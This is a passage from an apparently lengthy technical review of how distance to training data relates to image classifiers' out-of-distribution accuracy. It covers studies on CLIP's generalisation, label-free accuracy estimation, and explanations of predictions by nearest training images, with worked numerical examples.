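Performance is the squared correlation between predicted and actual responses, adjusted for the noise in each neuron. On the high-value splits, it fell least for a model using CLIP's features on images with high colour temperature, to 66% of its level on in-distribution images. It fell most for a model using a vision transformer's features on highly saturated images, to 20%.

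To explain these drops, Madan and colleagues took the cosine distance from each test image to the closest training image, then averaged over the test images:

D = (1/n) Σⱼ minₖ [1 − cos(tⱼ, sₖ)],

where tⱼ and sₖ are the feature vectors of test image j and training image k, and n is the number of test images. For example, if three test images lie 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 from their closest training images, D is 0.3.

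Across all attribute splits and sessions, D had a Spearman correlation of −0.45 with performance, which was stronger than the correlation for MMD or for a measure based on how accurately a classifier distinguishes training images from test images. One possible weakness of the classifier measure is that it has a ceiling. In a high-contrast split, every test image has more contrast than every training image, so a classifier that can detect contrast from the features would separate the two sets perfectly, whether the gap between them is large or small.

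A correlation of −0.45 is modest, since its square is only about 0.2. Pooling sessions with different neurons and images may have weakened it. As Madan and colleagues acknowledge, the networks had also probably been pretrained on similar pictures, so the results may not apply to images that are new to the networks themselves.

### Equal distances, unequal accuracy

In *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023) found that a network's accuracy can differ widely between test sets that lie almost equally far from the training data. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and measured distances to the CIFAR-10-C sets in its feature space. Two sets had Fréchet distances of 223.36 and 224.04, but the network's accuracy was 61.06% on the first and 46.99% on the second. Another pair had MMD values of 87.63 and 88.35, with accuracies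 of 66.53% and 47.73%.

Over all the CIFAR-10-C sets, however, the same network's error rate had a Spearman correlation of 0.964 with Fréchet distance. The correlation can be this high even though sets at the same distance can differ in accuracy by 14 points, because the sets range from barely to severely damaged. Over that range, ranking the sets by distance puts most of them in roughly the right order by error rate.

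Xie and colleagues propose measuring how well the test images separate into classes instead. Their dispersion score groups the images by the label the classifier gives them and computes

S = log [Σⱼ mⱼ ‖μⱼ − μ‖² / (k − 1)],

where mⱼ is the number of images in group j, μⱼ is the group's average feature vector, μ is the average over all the test images, and k is the number of classes. The score needs neither true labels nor training images, so it isn't a distance from the training data at all.

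Suppose a classifier separates two classes using one feature and ignores a second. The first feature has a mean of 3 in one class and −3 in the other, with a variance of 1 within each class. The table compares three test sets of 100 images, half from each class.

| Test set | Squared Fréchet distance | Dispersion score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the training data | 0 | 6.8 | 99.9% |
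| Second feature raised by 5 | 25 | 6.8 | 99.9% |
| Class means moved to 1 and −1 | 3.1 | 4.9 | 84.1% |

Fréchet distance is much larger for the harmless shift than for the harmful one. The dispersion score changes only when the classes move closer together. In the last row, the group averages are about 1.17 and −1.17 instead of 1 and −1 because the score groups images by predicted label, not true class. With natural logarithms, S is therefore log(100 × 1.17²) ≈ 4.9.

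On CIFAR-10-C, the dispersion score had an average R² of 0.972 across three networks, compared with 0.874 for Fréchet distance. On Office-31, a collection of photographs of office objects from different sources, the dispersion score had an R² of about 0.8 or higher with all three networks, while Fréchet distance reached at most 0.144. The reported correlations seem to rest on about six data points per network, so they are rough.

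The dispersion score fails on adversarial images because they form well-separated groups with the wrong labels, so the score rises as accuracy falls. Xie and colleagues found that its predictions for these images were worse than those of four other methods.

*Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021) had also described Fréchet distance and MMD as uninformative about accuracy under distribution shift. In its results, measures that correlated strongly with accuracy did not always predict it well. A measure based on telling two datasets apart had the second-highest correlation with accuracy but predicted it worst on natural shifts, because the researchers had fitted the measure to artificial ones. Fréchet distance and MMD had the lowest correlations but predicted accuracy on unseen shifts better than that measure did. Estimates based on the classifier's confidence were the most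 accurate, though usually too optimistic on natural shifts.

Distance predicts errors more reliably within a single dataset. In *Characterizing Generalization under Out-Of-Distribution Shifts in Deep Metric Learning*, Milbich, Sinha and colleagues (2021) studied networks that search for images of the same class as a query image, where none of the test classes appear in training. They swapped classes between the training and test sets to increase the Fréchet distance between the sets step by step. Performance fell steadily as the distance grew for every method they tried, on collections of bird, car and product images. They caution that a given distance may not mean the same thing in two datasets.

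### Estimating accuracy from the model's outputs

Most of the newest methods for estimating accuracy without labels use the classifier's class probabilities instead of a distance in feature space. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, attribute this shift partly to the often inconsistent link between distance and accuracy. The simplest alternative to distance is average confidence, the probability of each image's top class averaged over the test images. It fails when a classifier confidently gives nearly every image the same label.

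Deng and colleagues therefore combine confidence with the variety of the predicted labels. They put the class probabilities in a matrix with one row per image and compute its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values, scaled so that the maximum is 1. With four images and two classes, the score is 1 if the predictions are confident and split evenly between the classes, 0.71 if they are confident but all for the same class, and 0.5 if every probability is 50%. The nuclear norm was the most robust of the 12 measures they compared, although measures of this type can fail when some classes are much rarer than others.

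Networks also tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. Suppose a classifier labels 900 validation images as harmless with 95% confidence and 90% accuracy, and 100 as cancer with 60% confidence and 80% accuracy. Its overall confidence is 91.5% and its accuracy is 89%, so a single correction for both classes would subtract 2.5 points. If a new hospital's images receive the two labels equally often, average confidence is 77.5%, which the correction lowers to 75%. Correcting each class separately gives 85%, which is the true accuracy if each label is still as reliable as before.

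Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* with a tool called MOVAL, which also combines several measures of confidence. In tests across 6,572 settings, MOVAL reduced the estimation error by 43% on real-world classification tasks compared with earlier methods. They accept that distance can indicate performance well, but object that using it requires keeping the validation data or fitting an additional regression model.

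A classifier's probabilities can be misleading when the images change, so *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds CLIP as a reference encoder. The paper's method, FRAP, uses CLIP to label the same images and rescales CLIP's probabilities to match the classifier's level of confidence. It then blends the two sets of probabilities, giving more weight to whichever model is more confident about an image. If the classifier gives 80% to dog and 20% to cat, and CLIP gives 40% and 60%, the blend is about 63% dog and 37% cat. The agreement score between the classifier and the blend is 0.8 × 0.63 + 0.2 × 0.37 = 0.58, compared with 0.68 if CLIP had given the same probabilities as the classifier. FRAP counts images that score below a threshold as errors, and sets the threshold using labelled in-distribution images.

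Across 18 groups of test sets, FRAP's estimates were off by an average of 6.5 percentage points, compared with 6.7 for COTT, the next best method, and 12.3 for average confidence. FRAP was the most accurate method on only six of the 18 groups. On MNIST, its error was 12.4 points, while average confidence was off by 2.0. Replacing CLIP's answers with random ones raised the average error only to 8.1 points, so the classifier's own predictions account for much of FRAP's accuracy.

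COTT also uses a distribution distance, but it compares the predicted class probabilities with the expected mix of labels. Shifts that don't affect the classifier's predictions, such as Caltech's simple backgrounds, don't show up in these probabilities, which may be why a distance works better on them than on features.

AutoEval's original idea is also still in use. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) describes an evaluator that learns to estimate performance from differences between training and test data, and is intended to work on previously unseen models.

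### Why the findings differ

The studies that favour the closest point and those that find distance unreliable mostly tested different rules for measuring distance. Xie and colleagues compared whole distributions by Fréchet distance and MMD but didn't test the distance to the closest training image, so their results don't contradict those of Madan and colleagues. The choice of rule should matter most when the training data are varied, as with a mixture of augmentations, because the average can then lie far from every training example. When the training data are of a single type and the test images are increasingly damaged, the distances to the average and to the closest point probably grow together, and either may predict errors.

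Studies also differ in whether they compare many models on one test set or one model on many test sets. Mintun and colleagues computed a separate correlation for each corruption, so their results didn't depend on some corruptions being harder than others. That difference in difficulty does matter when one model is tested on many corruptions. Suppose noise at distances 2, 4 and 6 causes error rates of 20%, 40% and 60%, while blur at distances 5, 7 and 9 causes 10%, 14% and 18%. Error rises with distance within each corruption, but the rank correlation between distance and error across all six test sets is −0.26.

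Distances in pixel space or in CLIP's features don't depend on the classifier, so they can't be used to predict which of several trained classifiers will do best. Distances in each classifier's own features do vary between classifiers, but they are hard to compare because their scale varies too, for example when one network has longer feature vectors.

How well distance predicts error also depends on the kind of shift. Artificial damage comes in graded severities, and both distance and error tend to rise with severity, which produces high correlations. Natural shifts, such as those in Caltech and Office-31, mix harmful changes with harmless ones. A classifier gets every image from a new class wrong, whatever its distance from the training data. The steady decline that Milbich and colleagues found applies to searching for similar pictures, where a network can still succeed with classes it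 has never seen.

### From test sets to single predictions

All these correlations describe whole test sets or whole models. Even if we knew that a classifier was right on exactly 61% of a test set, we wouldn't know which 39% of its predictions were wrong.

When the correlation is modest, distance also ranks many pairs of test sets in the wrong order. If distance and performance follow a bivariate normal distribution, a Spearman correlation of −0.45 means that the more distant of two random test sets has the worse performance about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At −0.91, the figure is about 87%.

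Measuring each image's distance separately doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 10% of images, and distance separates its errors from its correct predictions with an AUROC of 0.7. If both groups of distances are normally distributed with equal variance, the classifier is still wrong on 5% of the closest half of the images and about 1.2% of the closest 1%. A user who trusts only the predictions on nearby images accepts fewer wrong labels, but no distance is small enough to guarantee that a label is correct.

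Guarantees require other methods and further assumptions. Conformal prediction gives each image a set of possible labels, such as "dog or cat", that includes the correct label with a chosen frequency. Its basic form assumes that new images are exchangeable with the labelled images used to set it up, meaning that their order carries no information. A distribution shift breaks that assumption, although some versions of the method relax it. MOVAL offers no such guarantee for individual predictions, and its developers treat estimating a model's overall performance as a separate goal.

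## Whether similar training images cause correct predictions

A classifier can make fewer errors on images close to its training data even if the similar training images don't help, because images far from the training data may also be harder to label. People photograph and draw common objects in typical poses more often than rare objects in odd ones. A clear side view of a dog is therefore likely to have a close match in a large training set, but it would be easy to label even without one.

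A classifier can be more accurate on images that have a close match in its training data even if the matches have no effect on its predictions. For example, a test set might be half typical drawings and half odd ones, and a classifier might label 70% of the typical drawings and 30% of the odd ones correctly, whatever else is in its training data. If 80% of the typical drawings and 20% of the odd ones have a close match among the training images, accuracy is 62% on drawings with a match and 38% on those without.

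To separate the two explanations, researchers can remove the close matches from the training set, train a new network on the rest, and test it on the same images. The test images are as hard as before, so a clear fall in accuracy must come from the change in the training data.

### Close matches in web data

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) ran this experiment with CLIP in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* CLIP can label images without training on a fixed list of classes, by choosing the class whose caption, such as "a photo of a dog", is most similar to the image. It labels the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch far better than networks trained on ImageNet. One possible reason is that LAION-400M, the web dataset used to train open versions of CLIP, contains very similar drawings.

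The researchers used the features of an already trained CLIP model to find the LAION image with the highest cosine similarity to each test sketch. CLIP correctly labelled 35% of the sketches whose best match had a similarity of only 0.38, and up to 69% of those with a duplicate in LAION. The best match in LAION was closer than the best match in ImageNet's training set for 97.9% of the sketches, but for only 16.8% of ImageNet's validation photographs.

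The most similar training images are near-duplicates of test images. LAION contains near-duplicates of 1,553 of the 50,889 test sketches (3.1%), while ImageNet's training set contains them for only 18. Of ImageNet's validation photographs, 1,336 have a near-duplicate in ImageNet's training set and 70 have one in LAION. Even if CLIP labelled all 1,553 sketches correctly only because of their near-duplicates, that would account for about 3 percentage points of its accuracy on the sketches.

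The true number of duplicate sketches may be higher. Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, found overlap between training and test images in all seven datasets they checked, at rates of up to 10%. They counted two images as nearly identical if their CLIP features had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. In a trial with known copies, they found every unaltered copy with this threshold, but only 16% of copies that had been cropped, rotated, recoloured or otherwise changed. The count of duplicate sketches used a similar threshold with a different version of CLIP, so it probably missed altered copies too.

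### Removing the closest images

Mayilvahanan and colleagues first removed images in bulk from LAION-200M, a version of LAION without most of its internal duplicates. Removing the images most similar to the test sketches lowered accuracy on the sketches much faster than removing random ones. Accuracy rose from 48.6% to 50.2% after they removed the least similar half. But each of these steps removed at least 50 million images, far more than the number of close matches.

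The main experiment is more selective:

1. Add ImageNet's training images to LAION-200M, with captions that name their classes.
2. For each test sketch, find the most similar ImageNet training image and record its similarity as the limit.
3. Remove every LAION image that is more similar to a test sketch than that sketch's limit allows.
4. Train CLIP from scratch on the remaining images and test it on the sketches.

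For example, if a sketch's best match in ImageNet has a similarity of 0.6, the method removes LAION images with similarities of 0.9 and 0.7 to that sketch but keeps one at 0.55. Afterwards, no remaining LAION image is closer to any test sketch than that sketch's closest ImageNet image.

The researchers repeated this for five other test sets, including ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. The table shows accuracy in percent.

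| Training data | Images removed | ImageNet validation | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M and ImageNet | None | 68.66 | 50.21 | 72.90 |
| Pruned for ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.34 | 44.78 | 69.35 |
| Pruned for ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.71 | 46.92 | 69.48 |
| Pruned for all six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.05 | 44.12 | 67.88 |

Pruning for ImageNet-Sketch removed about 4% of the training images and lowered accuracy on the sketches by 5.4 points. Chance differences between training runs can't explain this drop, because accuracy on the sketches stayed between 49.58% and 50.45% in four other versions, each with fewer than 400,000 images removed. Close matches therefore cause some of CLIP's correct predictions. But accuracy fell by only about a tenth, even though nearly every sketch lost its closest match.

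Among networks trained on ImageNet, accuracy on photographs predicts accuracy on sketches. Given that relationship, Mayilvahanan and colleagues would expect a network with the pruned CLIP's accuracy on photographs, 68.34%, to reach roughly 14% on sketches. The pruned CLIP reaches 44.78%, about 31 points higher. CLIP's lead was 36 points before pruning, so pruning removed only about 15% of it. The 14% is an estimate, but a real ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet also does worse on sketches than the pruned CLIP. It labels only 27.58% of them correctly, despite labeling 77.21% of the photographs correctly.

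Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that high similarity between training and test images isn't the main reason for CLIP's performance, and that the scale and diversity of its training data probably matter more.

### What the pruning leaves behind

This conclusion relies on the pruned data being no closer to the sketches than ImageNet is. That is true of the nearest image but not of the next nearest ones. Pruned LAION has 8.86 million images whose similarity to a test sketch is more than 90% of the limit, while ImageNet has 131,087, a ratio of 68 to 1. Across the six test sets, the counts in the paper give ratios from about 4 to 68, although the range stated in its text is 5 to 20.

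A sketch with a similarity limit of 0.6 might therefore have one ImageNet image at 0.6 and dozens of LAION images at 0.59. The nearest-neighbour distance is almost the same for both training sets, but the distance to the 50th-nearest image, the kind of measure Sun and colleagues prefer, would probably be much smaller for LAION. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the many images near the limit to have a large effect on CLIP's performance. Their experiment rules out the nearest image as the main cause, but not a dense group of fairly similar images.

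A small drop also doesn't prove that the removed images had little influence on CLIP, because it may have used images it didn't need. If any one of ten dog sketches would be enough for the network to recognise a sketched dog, it would still recognise one after the closest three were removed, even if the original network drew on all ten.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues also point out that pruning for a sketch of a dog leaves many sketches of other animals and objects in the training data. CLIP might recognise the dog by combining what it learned from photographs of dogs with what it learned from sketches of cats.

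The method also removes only images that are close to a test image in CLIP's feature space. As a check, the researchers recomputed the nearest-neighbour similarities with a larger CLIP model. The correlation between the two sets of similarities ranged from 0.80 for ObjectNet, a set of photographs with unusual viewpoints and object positions, to 0.93 for the ImageNet validation set, and was 0.87 for ImageNet-Sketch.

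The check offers limited reassurance because it covered only neighbours in ImageNet's training set, while the pruning took place in LAION. Both encoders are versions of CLIP, so both may miss the same similarities. A high correlation also doesn't mean that pruning with either one would remove the same images, and the researchers didn't prune with the second encoder and retrain. They acknowledge that they can't guarantee they removed every highly similar image.

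### Removing a whole style

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), a later study by some of the same researchers, removed a visual domain (a group of images with a common style) instead of near neighbours. The researchers labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. They labelled an image natural if it kept fine texture, as photographs do, and a rendition if its texture was flat or simplified, as in most sketches, paintings and clip art.

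They used these labels to train classifiers to sort the rest of LAION-200M, and set the thresholds so that 98% of the images assigned to a domain belonged there. This produced about 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. The remaining 64% of LAION-200M could not be classified with enough certainty to use. They also cleaned the test sets, because some that were meant to contain only renditions included photographs.

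The same classifiers showed that the earlier pruning had changed the mix of styles only slightly. Renditions made up at least 7.9% of LAION-200M before pruning and at least 6.4%, or more than 11 million images, after pruning for all six test sets.

The researchers then trained CLIP on several sets of about 57 million images. The table shows average accuracy in percent on the cleaned test sets.

| Training images | Natural test images | Renditions |
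|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.72 | 17.81 |
| 13 million replaced with renditions | 38.97 | 40.78 |
| 16 million replaced with renditions | 38.58 | 42.07 |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 36.99 | 39.58 |

CLIP's accuracy on renditions is 55% lower when it is trained without renditions than when it is trained on a random sample of LAION. The earlier pruning lowered accuracy on sketches by only 11%. The drop from removing renditions was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so adding more photographs doesn't seem to make up for the missing styles.

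The new result is compatible with the 2023 study, although Mayilvahanan and colleagues write that it directly challenges it. Pruning near neighbours showed that, for most test sketches, CLIP doesn't need a very similar training image. It does largely need some renditions in its training data, as removing the domain showed, and this undermines the idea that CLIP can handle styles it has hardly seen.

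The second experiment has its own weaknesses. The researchers didn't control which objects appear in each domain, so the natural images may lack some classes that people mostly draw. But a severe shortage would probably also have lowered accuracy on photographs, and that accuracy was slightly higher than with the random sample. The experiment also doesn't show which renditions matter, because the researchers removed sketches of dogs and sketches of everything else together.

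Retraining CLIP takes a lot of compute, so *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (Son, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead tried to make a trained CLIP forget images from DomainNet, a dataset with several styles. They trained it further until a classifier could no longer distinguish its features for DomainNet images from its features for random noise. Accuracy fell from 57.9% to 45.5% on DomainNet's sketches, and from 12.1% to 0.3% on Quickdraw, its very simple doodles. But accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs also fell, from 54.2% to 48.8%, while accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch barely changed, from 32.3% to 30.7%. CLIP had evidently not forgotten sketches in general, so this method is a poor substitute for retraining without them.

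Another option is to keep the training data unchanged and design test images unlike anything on the web. *LAION-C* (2025) introduced six new kinds of distortion, because models trained on web data may already have seen the blur and noise in ImageNet-C. The new distortions are hard for current models, but the best models now match or beat the best human observers. This suggests that networks can cope with some changes they haven't seen, although it is hard to prove that web data contains nothing similar.

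### Known objects in new styles

To recognise a dog sketch, a network might need to train on other dog sketches, or only on photographs of dogs and sketches of other things. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* by controlling which classes appeared in each style of CLIP's training images. Every version trained on photographs of all the classes, and the test always used sketches of the same held-out classes. The possible answers included all of DomainNet's classes. The table shows the percentage accuracy for each set of images added to the training photographs.

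| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on held-out sketches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5 |
| Sketches of other possible answers | 19.2 |
| Sketches of classes that are not possible answers | 27.1 |
| Four other styles | 30.1 |
| Four other styles and sketches of other possible answers | 28.1 |
| Four other styles and sketches of classes that are not possible answers | 36.9 |
| Four other styles and sketches that include the held-out classes | 44.3 |

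Most of the improvement doesn't require sketches of the tested classes. Other styles and unrelated sketches raise accuracy from 19.5% to 36.9%, and including the tested classes among the sketches raises it to 44.3%. Kempf and colleagues suggest that this also explains why pruning near neighbours had little effect in 2023, since many styles and other sketches remained in the training data. They caution that other factors could be involved, and their training sets had at most about 10 million images.

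In the table, adding sketches of other possible answers brings the training data closer to the test images in style but lowers accuracy from 30.1% to 28.1%, which distance alone wouldn't predict. Kempf and colleagues suspect a shortcut, in which CLIP learns that a sketch always shows one of the classes it has seen sketched. Sketches of classes outside the list of answers don't have this effect.

CLIP almost always fails to recognise Quickdraw doodles of objects it has seen only in other styles, even though it has seen doodles of other objects. It correctly labelled 50.7% of doodles from classes it had seen as doodles, but only 1.7% from the other classes. The researchers suspected that captions naming the style were responsible, and removed them. The doodles' features then moved closer to those of other styles, but accuracy on the unseen classes fell to 0.7%. The network still processed doodles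 differently from other images in earlier layers. Closeness in the final features therefore doesn't guarantee that a network can apply what it learned from nearby images.

Models are much better at combining known objects within ordinary pictures. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested CLIP on pictures with combinations of objects that never occur together in its training data. CLIP found pictures matching a caption about as well for new combinations as for familiar ones. Its success depended on how often each object occurred separately, and the researchers summarised these frequencies with their geometric mean. If one object appears in 100 training images and another in 10,000, the mean is √(100 × 10,000) = 1,000.

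This evidence suggests that CLIP needs many examples of the individual objects more than it needs a close match to the whole image. However, the study probably overcounts new combinations, because it counted an object as present only if the caption mentioned it and an image-tagging network also found it. This method misses background objects that captions leave out. The study also covers only objects, not styles.

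*Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024) also tested whether similar training images lead to correct predictions. It started from CLIP models, trained them further on some styles and tested them on another. An image's similarity to the closest training image in LAION only weakly predicted whether the final model labelled it correctly. The similarity that the original CLIP computed between the image and the caption with its correct label was a much better predictor. CLIP uses this same similarity to choose a label, so a high value often means that it could already label the image before the further training.

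*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) gives a geometric account of how a network could recognise a new combination far from every training image. It argues that the features must be a sum of separate parts, such as one for the object and one for the style, and that these parts must point in nearly perpendicular directions. For example, suppose a photograph of a dog has the features (3, 0), a photograph of a cat has (−3, 0) and a sketch of a cat has (−3, 4), and the network labels an image a dog if the first feature is positive and a cat if it is negative. If the sketch style adds (0, 4) to any object, a sketch of a dog lies at (3, 4). Its nearest training image is 4 away, but the network still labels it a dog. If the style added (−4, 4) instead, the dog sketch would lie at (−1, 4) and be labelled a cat.

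In tests of CLIP and SigLIP models, accuracy on unseen combinations was higher when features were closer to this pattern. This is again a correlation, but *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) varied the training data directly. It found that training a network on more combinations of concepts brought its features closer to such sums, while simply adding more data did not have the same benefit. It also proved that features with this structure allow perfect generalisation from a few observed combinations. DINO and CLIP did better than chance on new combinations but made many errors, so their features probably only partly have this structure.

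## Explaining single predictions by the nearest training images

Retraining a classifier without some of its training images shows how much its accuracy on a whole test set depends on them. Users often have a narrower question, such as why the classifier labelled one picture a dog. People often answer this by showing the closest training images and suggesting that the classifier chose "dog" because the picture resembles them. This explanation is true only if the classifier uses the picture's similarity to those images to compute the label.

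### When the explanation is exact

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, prove that under two conditions a class score is exactly a weighted sum of similarities to the training images. First, training must include a penalty λ‖W‖² on the weights W of the last layer. Second, it must have reached a stationary point, where tiny changes to the weights no longer change the total of the training error and the penalty. For a test image with features f and n training images with features fᵢ,

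score for class c = Σᵢ αᵢ (fᵢ · f), with αᵢ = −(1 / 2λn) × ∂Lᵢ/∂sᵢ,

where Lᵢ is the error on training image i and sᵢ is that image's own score for class c.

The proof uses the fact that, at a stationary point, the gradients of the penalty and the average loss with respect to the weights w for class c sum to zero, so 2λw = −(1/n) Σᵢ (∂Lᵢ/∂sᵢ) fᵢ. Dividing by 2λ gives w = Σᵢ αᵢ fᵢ, and substituting this into the score w · f gives the formula.

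Suppose there are only two training images, with weights of 0.5 and −0.4, and their inner products with the test image are 0.9 and 0.2. The score is 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.37. The first image raises the score by 0.45 and the second lowers it by 0.08. Yeh and colleagues call an image that raises the score excitatory and one that lowers it inhibitory.

Even in this exact case, the nearest image doesn't always add the most to the score. With the usual training error for classifiers, αᵢ is proportional to 1 − p for images of class c and to −p for all others, where p is the probability that the network gives class c. A typical dog that the network labels with 99% confidence therefore has a fiftieth of the weight of an ambiguous dog at 50%. If their weights are 0.01 and 0.5, and their inner products with the test image are 0.9 and 0.5, the typical dog adds 0.009 to the score and the ambiguous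 one adds 0.25.

Inhibitory images can help explain errors. In a set of animal photographs, the network mislabelled 15 of 181 antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among the most inhibitory. Each of the four contained antelopes but was labelled as another animal in the picture, such as a zebra or an elephant. Yeh and colleagues conclude that these labels caused the network to lower the antelope score for pictures with small antelopes and other large objects. They suggest removing such images or allowing several labels per picture.

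Many networks don't meet the two conditions. For these, Yeh and colleagues refit the last layer with the penalty so that its outputs match the original network's. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the two sets of outputs was almost 1. Refitting took about seven seconds, and explaining each test image then took 0.1 seconds. Influence functions, which estimate how the error on a test image would change if one training image were left out, took 267 seconds per test image.

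The decomposition treats the features as fixed, although the training images also shaped the earlier layers that compute them. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) counts this as a drawback compared with influence functions, which use the whole model. Removing an image with a contribution of 0.45 and retraining would not necessarily lower the score by 0.45. For instance, if the training set contained a second copy of the image, the copy's weight would rise and offset part of the drop.

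### Neighbours from another space

The formula no longer holds if the similarities come from pixels or from a reference encoder such as CLIP, because the classifier doesn't use those similarities. The neighbours may still look sensible, but they would be the same for any classifier trained on the same images, including one that gave the picture a different label.

The training images nearest to a picture in pixel space often have a different label. For each CIFAR-10 test image, Yousefzadeh found the closest point on the convex hull of the training set, which is a weighted average of some training images. In the classifier's feature space, 78% of these training images had the same label as the test image, compared with 27% in pixel space. For one photograph of a cat, the four training images with the largest weights were all cats in feature space, but a cat, a car, a deer and a dog in pixel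 space.

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, turned these concerns into three tests of a similarity measure:

1. Rank the training images by similarity to a test image, once with the trained model and once with a model whose weights are random. The two rankings should have a correlation near zero, since a measure that gives the same ranking for both models can't explain what the trained one does.
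2. Check that the most similar training image belongs to the class that the model predicted. Otherwise the explanation amounts to "this is a cat because it resembles this dog".
3. Merge the original classes at random into two large ones, train a model on those, and check that the most similar image belongs to the same original class. If cats and frogs are both in the first large class, a frog is a poor explanation for a cat.

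The first test concerns faithfulness, or whether the explanation reflects how the model reached its answer. The other two concern plausibility, or whether users will find the explanation convincing. The table shows success rates for some of the measures, averaged over image, text and tabular data.

| Similarity measure | Depends on the model | Same class | Same original class |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 on the raw input | No | 0.615 | 0.644 |
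| L2 on the last hidden layer | Yes | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Cosine on the last hidden layer | Yes | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Cosine on all hidden layers | Not always | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Inner product on the last hidden layer | Not always | 0.579 | 0.284 |
| Influence function | Yes | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Inner product of gradients | Yes | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Cosine of gradients | Yes | 0.996 | 0.753 |

An image's gradient is the rate at which the model's error on that image changes as each weight changes. Two images have similar gradients if training on either would change the model in much the same way. For a linear classifier, the cosine similarity between two images' gradients is cos(r, r′) × cos(x, x′), where x and x′ are the inputs, and r and r′ are their predicted class probabilities with 1 subtracted from the probability of the labelled class.

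Suppose the model gives a test image probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for dog, cat and truck. Its predicted label is dog, so r = (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). A training dog with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 has r′ = (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1), and a training cat with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 has r′ = (0.1, −0.2, 0.1). Suppose also that the cat's input is closer to the test image's, with a cosine of 0.9 against the dog's 0.8. The dog's gradient is still closer, with a cosine of 0.79 against the cat's −0.59.

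The measure scores almost perfectly on the same-class test largely because it uses the training image's label and the model's prediction. Its 0.753 on the test with the original classes is better evidence that it finds relevant images, because Hanawa and colleagues found that cos(r, r′) alone did no better than chance there. But scores on that test differ only modestly, and even L2 distance on the raw input scored 0.644.

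Inner products do badly because they grow with vector length. Suppose the test image's vector has length 1. A training image with length 1 and a cosine of 0.9 with the test image has an inner product of 0.9, while one with length 10 and a cosine of 0.1 has an inner product of 1.0, so the less similar image ranks higher. Hanawa and colleagues found that a few training images with very long vectors kept coming up whatever the test image showed. But the exact formula of Yeh and colleagues also uses inner products, so an image that contributes a lot to a score may look like an odd choice to a user.

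### Classifiers that use neighbours to decide

Another way to make the explanation true is to let the neighbours determine the label. Deep k-nearest neighbours, which Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, introduced, does this with an ordinary trained network:

1. At each layer, find the k training images whose outputs have the highest cosine similarity to the test image's, with k = 75.
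2. For each possible label, count the neighbours over all layers that have a different label.
3. Compare this count with the counts for a separate set of labelled calibration images, each computed with its true label. The label's p-value is the share of calibration images with a count at least as high.
4. Choose the label with the highest p-value, and call that p-value the prediction's credibility. Its confidence is one minus the second-highest p-value.

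For example, a network with four layers gives 300 neighbours. Suppose 60 of them aren't dogs, and 150 of 750 calibration images have at least 60 neighbours whose labels differ from their own. The p-value for dog is then 150/750 = 0.2. If the next best label is truck, with a p-value of 0.004, the method predicts dog with a confidence of 0.996 but a credibility of only 0.2. The confidence is high because no other label fits, and the credibility is low because the training data support "dog" less strongly than they support the labels of most calibration images.

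Papernot and McDaniel report that this method is about as accurate as the original network (for example, 90.9% against 90.6% on SVHN). For CIFAR-10 photographs, a network trained on SVHN had an average softmax confidence of 52%, while the average credibility was 15%. For pictures of letters, a network trained on handwritten digits had averages of 33% and 6%. These averages exaggerate the improvement because the two scores are distributed differently on familiar images. Credibility is a p-value, so it is spread over the whole range, whereas softmax confidence was nearly always above 80%. Comparing the AUROC of each score would be fairer.

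The neighbours explain this method's label, because their labels determine it, but they may not explain the original network's label, which comes from its last layer and can differ.

Even the true nearest neighbours don't establish which shared property led to a prediction. Papernot and McDaniel examined a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football, which a standard ImageNet network labels as basketball. They used the last hidden layer to find the ten closest training images with that label. Seven showed black players and three showed white players, often with a ball in the air. These images alone can't establish whether the network relied on skin colour, the ball or the position of the arms. When Papernot and McDaniel cropped out the ball, the label changed to racket, and the nearest images in that class showed white tennis players with green lawns in the background. This suggests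 that the ball mattered, but doesn't rule out an effect of skin colour.

The trust score, from Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, leaves the classifier's label alone and uses neighbours only to check it. For each class, it first discards a small share of the training images in sparse regions, since these may be outliers. The score is then

distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one / distance to the predicted class.

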